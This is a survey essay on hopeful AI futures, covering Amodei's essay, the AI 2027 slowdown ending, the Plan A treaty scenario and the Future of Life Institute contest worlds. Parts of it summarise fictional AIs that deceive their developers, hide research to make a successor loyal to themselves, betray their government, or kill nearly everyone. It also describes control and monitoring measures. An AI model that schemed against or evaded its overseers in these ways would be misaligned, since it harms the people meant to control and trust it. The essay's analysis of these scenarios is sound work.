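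Petrini and Erkers consulted thirteen people on each scenario, and nobody contributed to both. Buterin, the economist Glen Weyl and two of Foresight's leaders advised on the d/acc scenario. Contributors to the Tool AI scenario included Cotton-Barratt, the economist Anton Korinek and staff from Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, which are all trying to build very general AI. Foresight warns that the scenarios don't represent any contributor's position.

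### Milestones on Metaculus

Foresight also worked with Metaculus to turn important milestones in each scenario into forecasting questions. These questions are the closest the programme has come to setting a target, because a milestone with a date and a clear test can show whether the world is moving towards a scenario. A $5,000 prize went to the eight people who left the best comments. It therefore rewarded good arguments rather than good forecasts, although nobody could yet have rewarded accuracy on the later milestones.

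According to Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, the prize ended in November 2025 and the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030. The page gives no forecasts and doesn't list any milestone as met or missed, so Foresight's own account leaves it unclear whether the world had moved closer to either pathway by late 2026. Without a regular tally, a policymaker who liked one of the scenarios would have trouble using the questions to guide policy.

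A more general forecast counts against the Tool AI scenario. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a displayed range of 2028 to 2036. If the median is right, somebody will build such a system about halfway through the ten years that people go without one in the scenario. The scenario is still possible, since a treaty or a frightening accident could change the forecast. But it requires people to choose a different course, and forecasters didn't expect them to do so soon enough.

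### Which kind of hope

Foresight uses "hope" in both senses. The Hope Drops and the inspiring resources fit the everyday one. *The Existential Hope Podcast* comes nearer to the 2015 concept when it describes the programme as mapping futures worth aiming for and "the breakthroughs needed to reach them". A breakthrough that made a good future much more likely would be a eucatastrophe. To apply the concept, Foresight would have to compare the chances of a good future with and without a particular breakthrough, and ask how much anyone could do to bring that breakthrough about. Greaves leaves open whether there are any plausible eucatastrophes that people can do much to cause.

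The Tool AI scenario shows why the comparison matters. Suppose that aiming for tools gives an 80% chance of a future worth 60, that racing to AGI gives a 30% chance of one worth 100, and that failure is worth nothing either way. Aiming for tools has the higher expected value, 48 against 30, even though it gives up the best outcome. Readers who share the Letter's view of posthuman life may think a world of tools is worth only 30. That lowers the expected value of aiming for tools to 24, so they should prefer the race.

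Foresight could start with the milestones it already has. It would need to tell forecasters what counts as a good 2035, and could then ask them how likely that outcome would be if the world reached a given milestone and how likely if it didn't.

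## Good futures written as dated forecasts

Foresight turned milestones from its scenarios into forecasting questions. Other writers put dates and quantities into the vision itself, so readers can later compare it with events. The best known is *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), in which the head of Anthropic argues that powerful AI could bring a century's worth of scientific and social progress within five to ten years of its arrival.

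### How a decade could hold a century

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead uses "powerful AI", which he defines by its abilities. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, including directing laboratory experiments, and it works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls these copies together a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

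Amodei then argues that such a country would be limited by things other than intelligence, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells take time to grow, and particle physicists lack the data to test all their theories. No amount of intelligence makes chaotic systems predictable, laws and habits restrict what people do, and nothing travels faster than light. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in days. But he expects AI to get around some of these limits, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

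Amodei bases his forecast for biology on a rough estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, these discoveries could come at least ten times as often. At ten a year, five to ten years would produce as many discoveries as 50 to 100 years at the current rate.

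The full century of progress depends on his further claim that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. If they drive half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, biology advances 5.5 times as fast, which gives 55 years of progress in ten.

Amodei offers several reasons to think that a shortage of talent holds discovery back. The same few people often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for gene editing. Many successful projects were small and poorly funded, and most didn't have to wait for one another. This is decent evidence that cleverness matters but weaker evidence for a tenfold speedup, because missed opportunities look obvious afterwards and his examples leave out ideas that seemed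 just as promising and failed.

The same list of limits explains why Amodei's confidence falls as he moves away from health. In biology, people slow progress mainly at the end, when a treatment needs clinical trials. Ending poverty depends on governments throughout, and he thinks that sharing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort. In politics, AI can help a dictator as much as a democrat, and he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy by itself. No experiment can settle the questions about work and meaning, which *Deep Utopia* also raises. Amodei also knows less about the later subjects. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, but describes himself as an informed amateur in economic development.

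Amodei leaves out uploaded minds and space travel because he thinks a "sci-fi" tone makes readers take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. Leaving them out also avoids the alien quality that Karnofsky found in utopias, since a world without cancer or Alzheimer's needs no explaining. But a century of progress in a decade is still an extreme claim. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland call his essay "commendable" but point out that things that once sounded like science fiction keep happening. They expect important people to keep making disclaimers like his even after the "country of geniuses" exists.

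### The essay two years later

Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. That January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. By the end of the year, AI had proved famous conjectures and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These abilities cover much of Amodei's list, though whether any system satisfies all of it is a matter of judgement.

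If the forecast period began in 2026, it ends between 2031 and 2036. That most diseases still had no cure in late 2026 is therefore not evidence for or against his forecast. The first sign of success would be a rise in the number of major discoveries, since the resulting treatments need years of trials.

Amodei's emphasis had changed by then. According to Axios, he wrote a sequel in January 2026 to jar people who vastly underestimate what could go wrong, including governments and technology companies. He still insisted he was optimistic. The sequel is consistent with the first essay, which describes a world where "everything goes right", but it makes that condition look much harder to meet.

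### The good ending of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote their extinction ending first, then went back and wrote a more hopeful one. The two endings divide in autumn 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, suspects that its best AI, Agent-4, is deceiving it. An Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the good ending depends on that vote and several later choices:

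- OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies, which contradict one another, and find that Agent-4 has been hiding research it wanted to use to make the next AI loyal to itself. They shut it down.
- The company replaces it with an AI that reasons in readable English. This one speeds up research only 20-fold, against 70-fold for Agent-4, but people can see when it is plotting.
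- The President merges the five closest American rivals into the project, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. This lets OpenBrain be careful and still overtake China.
- The Committee lets all its members read one another's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot in secret, and a majority keeps the 2028 election mostly fair.

The President turns down a compromise with China and chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". In July 2028 the two countries' superintelligences make a deal of their own. The Chinese AI doesn't care about China and betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. China's leaders sign a peace treaty that is only a decoy.

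At the end of the story, a committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials controls the AIs. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say the committee must eventually either give up this power or use it to end democracy, and they consider both outcomes plausible. In 2030, the AIs help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup they have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that the United States controls under the United Nations' name.

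Ordinary people live well in 2029. They have robots, fusion power and cures for many diseases, and a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty. Some do makeshift government jobs, and many settle into consumption or turn to religion. Inequality soars, though, and a Manhattan penthouse is further out of reach than ever. Each person has a superintelligent adviser on their phone, which answers honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly limits itself to real crime.

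Much of this also happens in the other ending. In both, people lose their jobs, but AIs in government manage the change so well that people are happy to be replaced, and new medicines arrive every week. In the bad ending, the AI then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. A person living in 2029 could not tell from daily life which ending they were in. Amodei's essay has the same problem, because cures could arrive on his schedule even if an AI were about to kill nearly everyone.

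Kokotajlo and colleagues say twice that the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. They describe it as their best guess at how humanity might "muddle through", assuming optimistically that alignment goes well and that virtuous people win the power struggles. They endorse the vote to slow down but not many of the other choices, and promised to publish their recommendations later.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, was the most developed scenario with a good ending that year. According to the AI Futures Project, it begins in a world like that of *AI 2027*, where superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing.

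In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes a deal between the American and Chinese governments that doesn't require trust. China accepts because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the supply of new ones is easy to control. The governments trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The writers estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

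From the early 2030s, both countries gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts. Up to billions of these AIs then work on alignment in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies watch them. In about 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, the two countries hand over to AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Politicians still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

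The writers base their schedule on the dangers of waiting. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. They calculate that if China hid the missing 1.5% of chips, it would need somewhat more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train such an AI on a university's equipment, where no inspector would find it.

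A broken deal could also be worse than no deal, because by then the racers would have 10 or 100 times as much computing power. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests that each country build its new data centres where the other can destroy them without starting a war. For example, America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) asked Kokotajlo what life would be like in 2036 and 2037, when only 8% of Americans have paid work. He expects that people will feel very rich and can live in new apartment buildings built by robots if they want to. He also expects today's political factions to fall apart and new ones to form around ideas that AIs have discovered.

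In the scenario, a citizen's dividend replaces wages. It rises 64-fold, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. National economies can at most double each year, so they could grow no more than fourfold in that time. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from the writers' decision to tie the dividend to computing power, and it is a poor guide to how much more a household could buy.

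One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan's data centre inspections won't help if a researcher publishes an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted to stop researchers from sharing such ideas. The plan's defenders replied that it already slows work on algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe. Secrecy does have that drawback, but the reply doesn't remove the danger the commenter described.

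A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site asked why a frightened American government wouldn't take over the AI companies, as the President partly does in the slowdown ending. Plan A depends on several companies continuing to compete, so a takeover would remove its main protection against a few people controlling everything.

The writers put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good" to people who probably won't listen.

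### How each vision could fail

Dates are useful only if missing them would count against the vision.

| Vision | What would show that it is failing | By when |
|---|---|---|
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | Biologists still make about one major discovery a year, and most diseases still have no cure | Five to ten years after powerful AI arrives |
| The slowdown ending | No company has an AI like Agent-4, or one has it and doesn't slow down | Late 2027 |
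| Plan A | AI takes over AI research while the United States and China have no verified deal | About the end of 2028 |

Amodei's forecast fails if the benefits come too long after powerful AI arrives, but he gives no date for its arrival. If the 2030s disappoint, a defender can say that the AI of 2026 didn't meet his definition, so the forecast period hadn't begun. Amodei could prevent this by naming a test for when AI counts as powerful.

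The slowdown ending has the most exact dates, though its writers don't treat them as firm predictions. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario shows roughly the most likely year for AGI, while the writers' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035, so they would not be very surprised if 2027 passed without AGI. A post on the blog Second Thoughts cited the writers' own estimates that the scenario's earlier steps were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. The companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction, but AI had sped up research only 17% as much as the scenario predicted for that point.

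Plan A fails if superintelligence comes too early. Alexander says that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure, so the year in the title isn't a deadline. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research is the end of 2028. The devices for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. To have them ready by then, developers would have to be working seriously on them by the end of 2026 or 2027.

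Some work on the devices has begun, and Alexander has recommended grants for it. The diplomacy is much less advanced. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a friendlier and more pragmatic tone on AI after the American president's visit to China in May, but the two countries are still far from letting inspectors into each other's data centres. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

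### Whose interest the hope serves

Anthropic sells AI, so an essay by its head about AI curing disease is good for business. Amodei himself says that companies praising their own technology can sound like propagandists, and gives this as a reason he usually talks about risks. A commentator in EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* disagrees with cynics who call the essay just a sales pitch, mainly because people need hope to make progress. That doesn't answer the cynics, since a sales pitch can give people hope too.

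Anyone can check the claims, whoever makes them. Historians of science can debate whether biology gets one major discovery a year, and they can count again in 2031. Amodei's stake in the result doesn't make the number wrong, but it is a good reason to count carefully.

Amodei writes that the basic development of AI, and many of its benefits, seem "inevitable" because powerful market forces drive them. That belief suits a company in the race. Waiting to see whether it comes true isn't a fair test, because people who accept it won't try to slow the race down. Plan A treats the pace as something governments can choose. It also forecasts a cure for cancer by 2035 under its slowdown, which falls within the five to ten years that Amodei allows if that period began in 2026. If that forecast is right, slowing down would mean patients lose little of what Amodei promises.

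## What community-written good futures assume and leave out

Plan A estimates how likely governments are to do what it requires. Readers of the contest worlds have to judge for themselves how much each happy ending depends on luck, and comparing the prizewinners makes that easier.

"Crossing Points" came third in the 2022 contest. Its five writers live in Britain, and several study how people use technology. In the Future of Life Institute's interview, two of them describe a future where human nature stays much the same. For example, an Indonesian grandfather has an advanced medical AI that still can't understand his dialect.

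### Nine prizewinners compared

AGI arrives by 2040 in all six worlds in the first table because the rules of the 2022 contest required it. In "Core Central", it arrives in 2040, the last year allowed.

| World | Strongest AI | What keeps it safe | Do its interests count? | Who objects or loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To Light" | One, built by a global alliance | Tests that reveal what it really expects to happen | It merges with humanity | People who refuse the life-extending medicine |
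| "Core Central" | One, with many semi-independent parts | Analysis of its intentions, and a large watchdog agency | No | Dictators, and people who want independent local AI |
| "Peace Through Prophecy" | Three, in sealed laboratories | Joint research under a treaty | Yes, AIs gain some rights | Countries that hoped to win the race |
| "Crossing Points" | A few, too costly for most uses | Regulation by a UN consortium | People treat it as a tool | Anti-technology extremists, and people with no data record |
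| "Digital Nations" | Many "digital persons" | A human upbringing | Yes, some found nations | Islanders who lose their land, and the poor for many years |
| "Hall of Mirrors" | One, in quarantine | Isolation and screened staff | Its keepers hold them as narrow as possible | Hundreds of millions of people stuck in AI-made pornography |

The second table covers daily life and adds three worlds: the comic-strip utopia from the 2022 contest and the two winners of the Foresight Institute's challenge.

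| World | Who governs | Income and daily life |
|---|---|---|
| "To Light" | Humans and AI together | Equal shares of all resources, and most waking hours in virtual reality |
| "Core Central" | States that rely on one AI, moving towards a world government | Robot butlers, longer lives and artificial friends |
| "Peace Through Prophecy" | Many experimental communities under a treaty | A legal limit on inequality, and much time spent on local projects |
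| "Crossing Points" | Existing states, with AI forecasts of policy | A basic income, AI tutors, hobbies and volunteering |
| "Digital Nations" | States, and nations without territory | Membership of several communities at once |
| "Hall of Mirrors" | A few big companies in America, a strong state in China | Credit from the government, office politics and AI therapists |
| The comic-strip utopia | People chosen by lot | Conversations with animals |
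| "Cities of Orare" | Cities guided by prediction markets | Better health and more evenly spread wealth |
| "Rising Choir" | Citizens, through mass online participation | A robot in every home and cheap energy |

Some of the agreement comes from the entry form. The Future of Life Institute required peace and a balance between the great powers. One prompt also asked for a new social institution that had played an important role, so every world had to include a successful reform.

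The writers of the six worlds in the first table chose the rest:

- In five worlds, the strongest AI is a single system or answers to a single authority. The exception is "Digital Nations".
- In three, people take AI safety seriously only after a fright.
- In three, some people refuse the new technology or fight against it.
- In two, AI minds have interests that humans recognise.

So much central control is surprising in a contest that asked for a balance of power. One possible reason is Wagner's suggestion, made before entering, that entrants might write about a treaty between great powers because the institute would be more willing to publish it, even though a secret group of geniuses at DeepMind might be a likelier route to a good 2045. An international body controls the strongest AI in three of the five centralised worlds, and of these, only "Hall of Mirrors" has a company controlling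 it. This fits Wagner's suspicion but can't confirm it, because there are so few worlds and judges chose all of them.

### Easy mode

Daniel Kokotajlo made the sharpest criticism of the contest's method in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's announcement, comparing the contest to a call for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. Such stories would assume a milder virus, better vaccines and a more obedient public, and policies based on them would fail against the real virus.

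Kokotajlo described writers as playing on "easy mode" when they make favourable assumptions about facts nobody controls, such as how difficult alignment is or whether the world gets a clear warning. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of being easy, and a cheap safety programme works only if it is, while an expensive one works either way. A minister who has read twenty stories in which alignment is easy may choose the cheap programme, which has an 80% chance of failing.

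He didn't object to happy or unlikely endings. He wanted entrants to start from a realistic world and describe actions that would steer it somewhere good, however hard those actions would be. People can attempt something difficult, but they can't choose whether a virus is mild. He also thought warning the people who would use the entries mattered more than warning the people writing them.

One of the organisers agreed that the interesting stories are those where things go well "due to agency rather than luck", but said some luck would always be involved. The institute later added a note to the announcement saying that the ground rules were meant to make entrants work out how to avoid wars and upsets of power as AGI arrives. Entrants could still attribute avoiding them to good luck.

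Wagner returned to the discussion as a finalist and admitted that his story makes some things too easy. In "Peace Through Prophecy", governments adopt prediction markets as if this were effortless and inevitable. Wagner thinks it is "a bit of a longshot" that would take many people a lot of work, and he hoped the story would inspire that work. Kokotajlo's standard allows stories about long shots that people can bring about. But a story that leaves out the work doesn't show readers what they would have to do, so Wagner's defence would be stronger if the story showed someone losing a few votes before governments adopt the markets.

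The three worlds where people need a scare can be judged the same way. In "Peace Through Prophecy", military AIs almost start a war and humans stop it in time. In "Core Central", several AIs run out of control without doing irreparable damage. Both worlds are lucky to get a warning they can survive. The researchers in "To Light" look for a warning by examining an AI before its release, and might report, for instance, that it expects humans to be extinct within fifty years. That is much closer to agency, although it depends on a method nobody has perfected. In the Future of Life Institute's interview, Yass worries that AIs built on language models learn how to lie before they learn to care what is true.

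Michael Vassar, the main writer of the winning entry "Hall of Mirrors", was harder on it than most critics were. He called its fast, safely handled AGI "extremely contrived" and told the Future of Life Institute that the society he describes had a more than 70% chance of falling apart well before 2045. He allowed himself several strokes of good luck but tried to avoid any with a probability below about 10%. That limit still permits very unlikely scenarios, since three independent events with a 10% chance each would all happen only one time in a thousand.

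Wagner was surprised by how pessimistic many of the finalists were about big companies and the climate. But they were seldom pessimistic about alignment, and many entrants didn't seem to realise that it was difficult.

### Alignment in 250 words

Entrants had fewer than 250 words to explain how their world kept AGI safe, so some vagueness was inevitable. The six worlds take three approaches. "To Light" and "Core Central" depend on reading an AI's intentions, while "Digital Nations" depends on raising AIs well. The other three limit what the strongest AI can do, by law, cost or isolation.

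"Core Central" describes the most detailed arrangements for keeping AI aligned. Its AGI has an architecture modelled on the human brain, and researchers analyse both its goals and how it plans to reach them. Around 10,000 people work with parts of the AI in a Preservation and Alignment Organisation, which looks for any Core that has started to drift. But John Burden told the Future of Life Institute that this organisation can only keep an already aligned AI aligned, and he conceded that nobody yet has the technical details of this intent analysis. "Core Central" therefore assumes the hardest step, aligning the AI in the first place, without explaining how.

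Limiting an AI avoids that step for a while. In "Hall of Mirrors", DeepMind's AGI, called Siren, makes music and writes books on a few carefully chosen subjects, and its keepers monitor even the people who hear the music. Vassar says that sooner or later the world will need something more permanent than keeping Siren's interests narrow and hoping that few people notice it. This is the most open admission in any of the six worlds that the problem remains unsolved.

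In "Crossing Points", the strongest systems need so much computing power that mainly governments and large companies use them. The team points out that AI runs in data centres that consume energy, which many stories leave out. But the need for so much computing power also makes the imagined world somewhat easier to govern. If the systems needed less, the UN consortium would have to regulate far more people with the same powers.

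### Reform without a fight

Most of these worlds depend on governments giving up some power, which governments usually do because the new arrangement works better. In "Core Central", some countries let the AI into their administrations and prosper, and the others follow. Burden thinks a leader would find it hard to refuse something that was visibly improving life in a neighboring country. That is plausible for a leader who needs votes, but a dictator who expects to lose power, as Burden says dictators would, has a good reason to refuse and can use the army to resist.

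"Peace Through Prophecy" better explains why countries would agree to limits. In its world, AI is changing so fast that no country can tell whether it will come out on top, so they all accept limits on whoever does. People agree to a change more easily before they know who will lose by it. Wagner, whose team created this world, told the Future of Life Institute that as a student he would have welcomed a technology that designed satellites automatically, but now that he is an aerospace engineer, he would petition his senator against it.

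This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. It works only while the uncertainty lasts. In Plan A, China signs a deal for almost the opposite reason, because it knows it is losing the race. The leading country then needs another reason to sign, such as fear of its own AI.

The "Crossing Points" team expected conflict to continue and tried to make it harmless. In their scenario, an AGI places stockpiles and trade routes where they will reduce tension between countries, which then start to quarrel over who controls the AGI. The AGI responds by creating a virtual war in which countries compete for shares in the right to update it. The team deserves credit for noticing that countries would have reason to fight over a peacemaking AGI. But a country that loses the virtual war has little reason to accept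 the result if it could win a real one.

A contest meant to appeal to everyone gives writers a reason to cut conflicts that would divide readers. Vassar wanted "Hall of Mirrors" to include a presidential election in 2032 in which mainstream Democrats allow blatant fraud to install a comedian as a third-party president. A teammate seems to have found this too political, and they left it out, although Vassar thought something like it could realistically happen.

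### Losing influence by degrees

The danger in the stories is usually an AI that turns on people or a war between states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that requires neither. Its co-authors include David Duvenaud, who convened the workshop on civilisation after AGI.

Their argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Once AI can do these things better or more cheaply, organisations that use it will outcompete those that don't. People then have less to withhold when an organisation treats them badly. They may still have votes and legal rights, but whoever gains wealth from AI can use that wealth to influence the laws and the news.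 Each step can look reasonable, yet people might lose so much influence that they could never get it back.

The adoption of "Core Central" could be a case study in how people can lose the practical ability to say no even if nobody intends a takeover. A government joins because its neighbours are getting richer. Citizens can refuse to share their data, but those who share it may get more benefits. By 2043 every government depends on the system, and leaving would be very expensive. Burden said he still wasn't sure how he felt about the imbalance of power between countries that join and countries that don't.

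In "Crossing Points", robots make manual labour much less valuable and a basic income spreads. The income keeps people out of poverty, but they can no longer threaten to strike. In "Digital Nations", people who dislike their nation can join another. Being able to leave protects them as long as nations want human members, but a nation that could replace its human members with digital persons might be happy for them to leave.

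Two worlds do better. Everyone in "To Light" owns an equal share of humanity's resources, so people keep some economic power after their work loses its value. The treaty in "Peace Through Prophecy" limits inequality and requires any country that exceeds the limit to tax the rich and pay the poor. It makes sense to agree on this early, while governments still need their citizens, but someone must be able to enforce it later.

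"Hall of Mirrors" shows a world where people have lost much of their power. American officials have influence mainly as celebrities, and only companies such as Microsoft and Walmart can still organise anything large. Most people owe more than they own, and their choices depend almost entirely on which products reach them first as children. Yet they have good medicine, cheap travel and fewer deaths from overdoses, and Vassar considers this fairly close to the best case. Readers may find the story depressing, but it shows why gradual disempowerment might meet so little resistance.

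The fixed end date can hide the same problem. Wagner noticed that an entrant could follow almost every rule while describing a world that keeps improving until 2045 but whose AI will kill everyone by 2050. He expected the judges to mark down such an entry as not very aspirational, but they could do so only if the writer told them what the AI would do.

### Hopes with their fears attached

Some writers did include the dark side of what they hoped for. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, surveyed 300 works and found four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear:

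- People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their humanity.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming obsolete.
- They hope AI will satisfy their desires, and fear that people will stop needing one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will rise up.

Cave and Dihal argue that each hope tends to become its matching fear when people lose control of the AI that was supposed to fulfil it. When a good future offers one of these hopes, readers can therefore look for the matching fear and ask what would prevent it.

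"To Light" passes the test on long life because Yass imagines why its holdouts believe the miracle medicine is a flesh-eating fungus. "Crossing Points" passes the test on work. AI first devalues the creative professions, and then handmade things come back into fashion, helped by software that credits people for small contributions. In "Hall of Mirrors", people can always be popular with AIs but don't find them fully satisfying as companions, so the hope and the fear both come partly true.

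The contest rules mostly kept the fourth pair out of the entries. Entrants had to keep the great powers in balance, so nobody could present a world where one country used AI to dominate the others as a success. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which had no such rule, does this. Without the rule, the contest might have attracted uglier worlds, but more writers would have had to explain why the winner should be trusted.

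### Refusers, digital minds and animals

None of the fourteen prompts covered people who refuse the new technology, what AI minds might want, or animals. Writers who addressed these subjects did so on their own initiative.

The three worlds with refusers treat them differently. In "To Light", everyone else keeps trying to win them over. Burden says of the people who resist "Core Central" that you can't make everyone happy all the time, and leaves them as a problem for later. The "Crossing Points" team thought hardest about them, drawing on a book about radical movements. In its world, a movement of "heavily unplugged men" rejects AI, and its most extreme members live off the grid or turn to terrorism. The team thinks such groups often show where a society is failing people. It doesn't excuse the violence, but it takes seriously the movement's complaint that nobody can buy goods or cross a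 border without handing over personal data. In the same world, migrants with no data record face discrimination because officials know nothing about them.

The visions differ more sharply on AI minds. Burden said his team gave "Core Central" no value for the AI itself, and that the system would probably remove a misaligned part of itself like a tumour. When the interviewer asked about a Core that only wanted to make the most beautiful music, he suggested it might be given another job. In "Digital Nations", such a Core could presumably start a country. Holly Oatley, who wrote the stories for "Peace Through Prophecy", compares the AIs in its sealed laboratories to children who will one day be ready to join the world. Her team at least noticed that a laboratory that protects humans also imprisons the AIs, but it still needed a way to decide when an AI was ready to leave and who could appeal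 a refusal.

Animals do better in several of these worlds, but mostly as a side effect. "Digital Nations" cuts back factory farming to help fight climate change. In "Crossing Points", an outbreak of cattle disease in the 2030s speeds up the switch to plant-based and cultured meat, though one of the writers doubts that people's attitudes to animals would change much. Yass goes further and suggests telling an AI to work out what humans and animals want, then do that. Only the comic-strip utopia puts animals near the centre, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) devoted a podcast episode to the idea of AI that lets people communicate with them.

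### A shorter timetable

In 2022, contest entrants could imagine a world with up to eighteen years to prepare for AGI. By July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was November 2030, and Kokotajlo expected AI to fully automate AI research by about the end of 2028. Some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

If the Metaculus median is right, AGI is about four years away. In that time, the world of "Peace Through Prophecy" would have to try out new institutions, nearly go to war, negotiate a treaty and finish the safety research. By 2045 it would also have lived with AGI for fourteen years instead of five, so the familiar governments and daily routines that the rules preserved would have to last much longer.

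"Hall of Mirrors" has dated because Siren is the only AI in its world capable of important original mathematics, which makes it easy to tell the dangerous system from the harmless ones. By late 2026, AI had proved famous conjectures, and not all such systems were locked away. Yass expected AGI to arrive abruptly, so "To Light" is least affected by a shorter timetable. But it relies on a global alliance to build the AI safely, and Yass said in the interview that the world probably couldn't create one yet.

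## Whether a vision should name the destination

Each of the contest worlds is a specific society with its own rulers, incomes and habits, and a reader who dislikes it has little reason to help build it. Other writers describe a condition from which people could choose well later, rather than an end state. Some imagine many communities side by side, so that each person can pick one. Others want humanity to become safer and wiser before it chooses an end state.

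### A utopia made of utopias

The American philosopher Robert Nozick wrote the best-known version in 1974, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Most of the book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. Nozick worried that nobody would find this inspiring. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* quotes his question, "Can it thrill the heart". He answered that a minimal state leaves people free to form communities around their own ideas of a good life.

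This answer rests on a thought experiment of Nozick's, which Bader sets out in *The framework for utopia*. Suppose anyone can create a world, and the people in it, just by imagining them. Those people have the same power, so they can leave for worlds of their own. If someone imagines a world full of servants, the servants will soon leave. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another stable world they would rather join. People want different things, so there will be many stable worlds and no single best one. Nozick doesn't allow creators to specify what the imagined people want, since a creator could then make them love any world.

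In Nozick's real-world version, communities take the place of imagined worlds. They can be socialist, monastic or very strict, as long as their members may leave. He also thought that even if one ideal pattern for society existed, it was "enormously unlikely" that anyone could design it, according to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023).

Bader points out that staying put proves less in real life than in the thought experiment. People may stay because moving costs too much or because somebody is forcing them, rather than because they have found their utopia. The objection matters most for people with few resources. Wolff says in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia* that a minimal state with a pure free market is more of a nightmare than a dream for the old, the sick and the poor. The right to leave is of little use to someone who can't afford the journey or whom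 no other community will take.

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a similar system with a stronger government. A wizard reveals an unknown group of islands and gives a free ship to any group big enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one, believers in pure capitalism found another, and people who want to lose weight found one that bans open boxes of doughnuts at work. A central government called UniGov stops the colonies from fighting or polluting one another and blocks broadcasts that a colony doesn't want. It also charges families extra if they use one colony's expensive schools and then move away to avoid its taxes.

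In an earlier version of the essay, Alexander traces the idea to an online role-playing game he started in 2011. About two dozen people ran countries in it, including a socialist commune and a copy of Plato's *Republic* in a giant cave. After about a year, some of the main players left. Others could run their own countries as they liked, but they disliked how much he was shaping the backstory and argued about his power over the game as a whole.

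Alexander doubts that the right to leave would change much in practice. Americans can already move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are. He treats Archipelago as a pure case for comparison with the real world and doesn't think it's a practical solution.

Karnofsky lets people move freely between worlds. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to the worlds on his scale, from the present one without its most obvious evils to a life of constant pleasure. People live long enough to try each door twice, for 60 or 70 years at a time, which takes about five centuries. Anyone can also design a new world and add a door for it.

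Before going through a door, each person decides how they will reconsider. They might keep a pass code that brings them back at any moment, or choose to forget the waiting room exists and find themselves there again after ten years. People who remember the room can't reliably convince those who have forgotten it, because that would spoil the others' choice.

### A child born into a closed community

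Suppose two parents join a strict religious community that has cut itself off from outsiders, and then have a daughter. By fourteen she no longer shares their beliefs. She never chose this life, so a system that relies on people choosing their community needs a rule for what happens to her.

Nozick would let her leave as an adult, and he saw that this isn't enough. He wrote that in some way "it must be ensured" that children learn about the alternatives, but he didn't say how. A libertarian blog post, *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, considers two methods. The first is for the state to require every community to teach children basic skills and something about other ways of life. The second, which the post favors, is to let neglected children sue their parents or the community's leaders once they grow up. The post adds that a community has to trade with outsiders for food and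 medicine, so parents will want their children to learn useful skills anyway.

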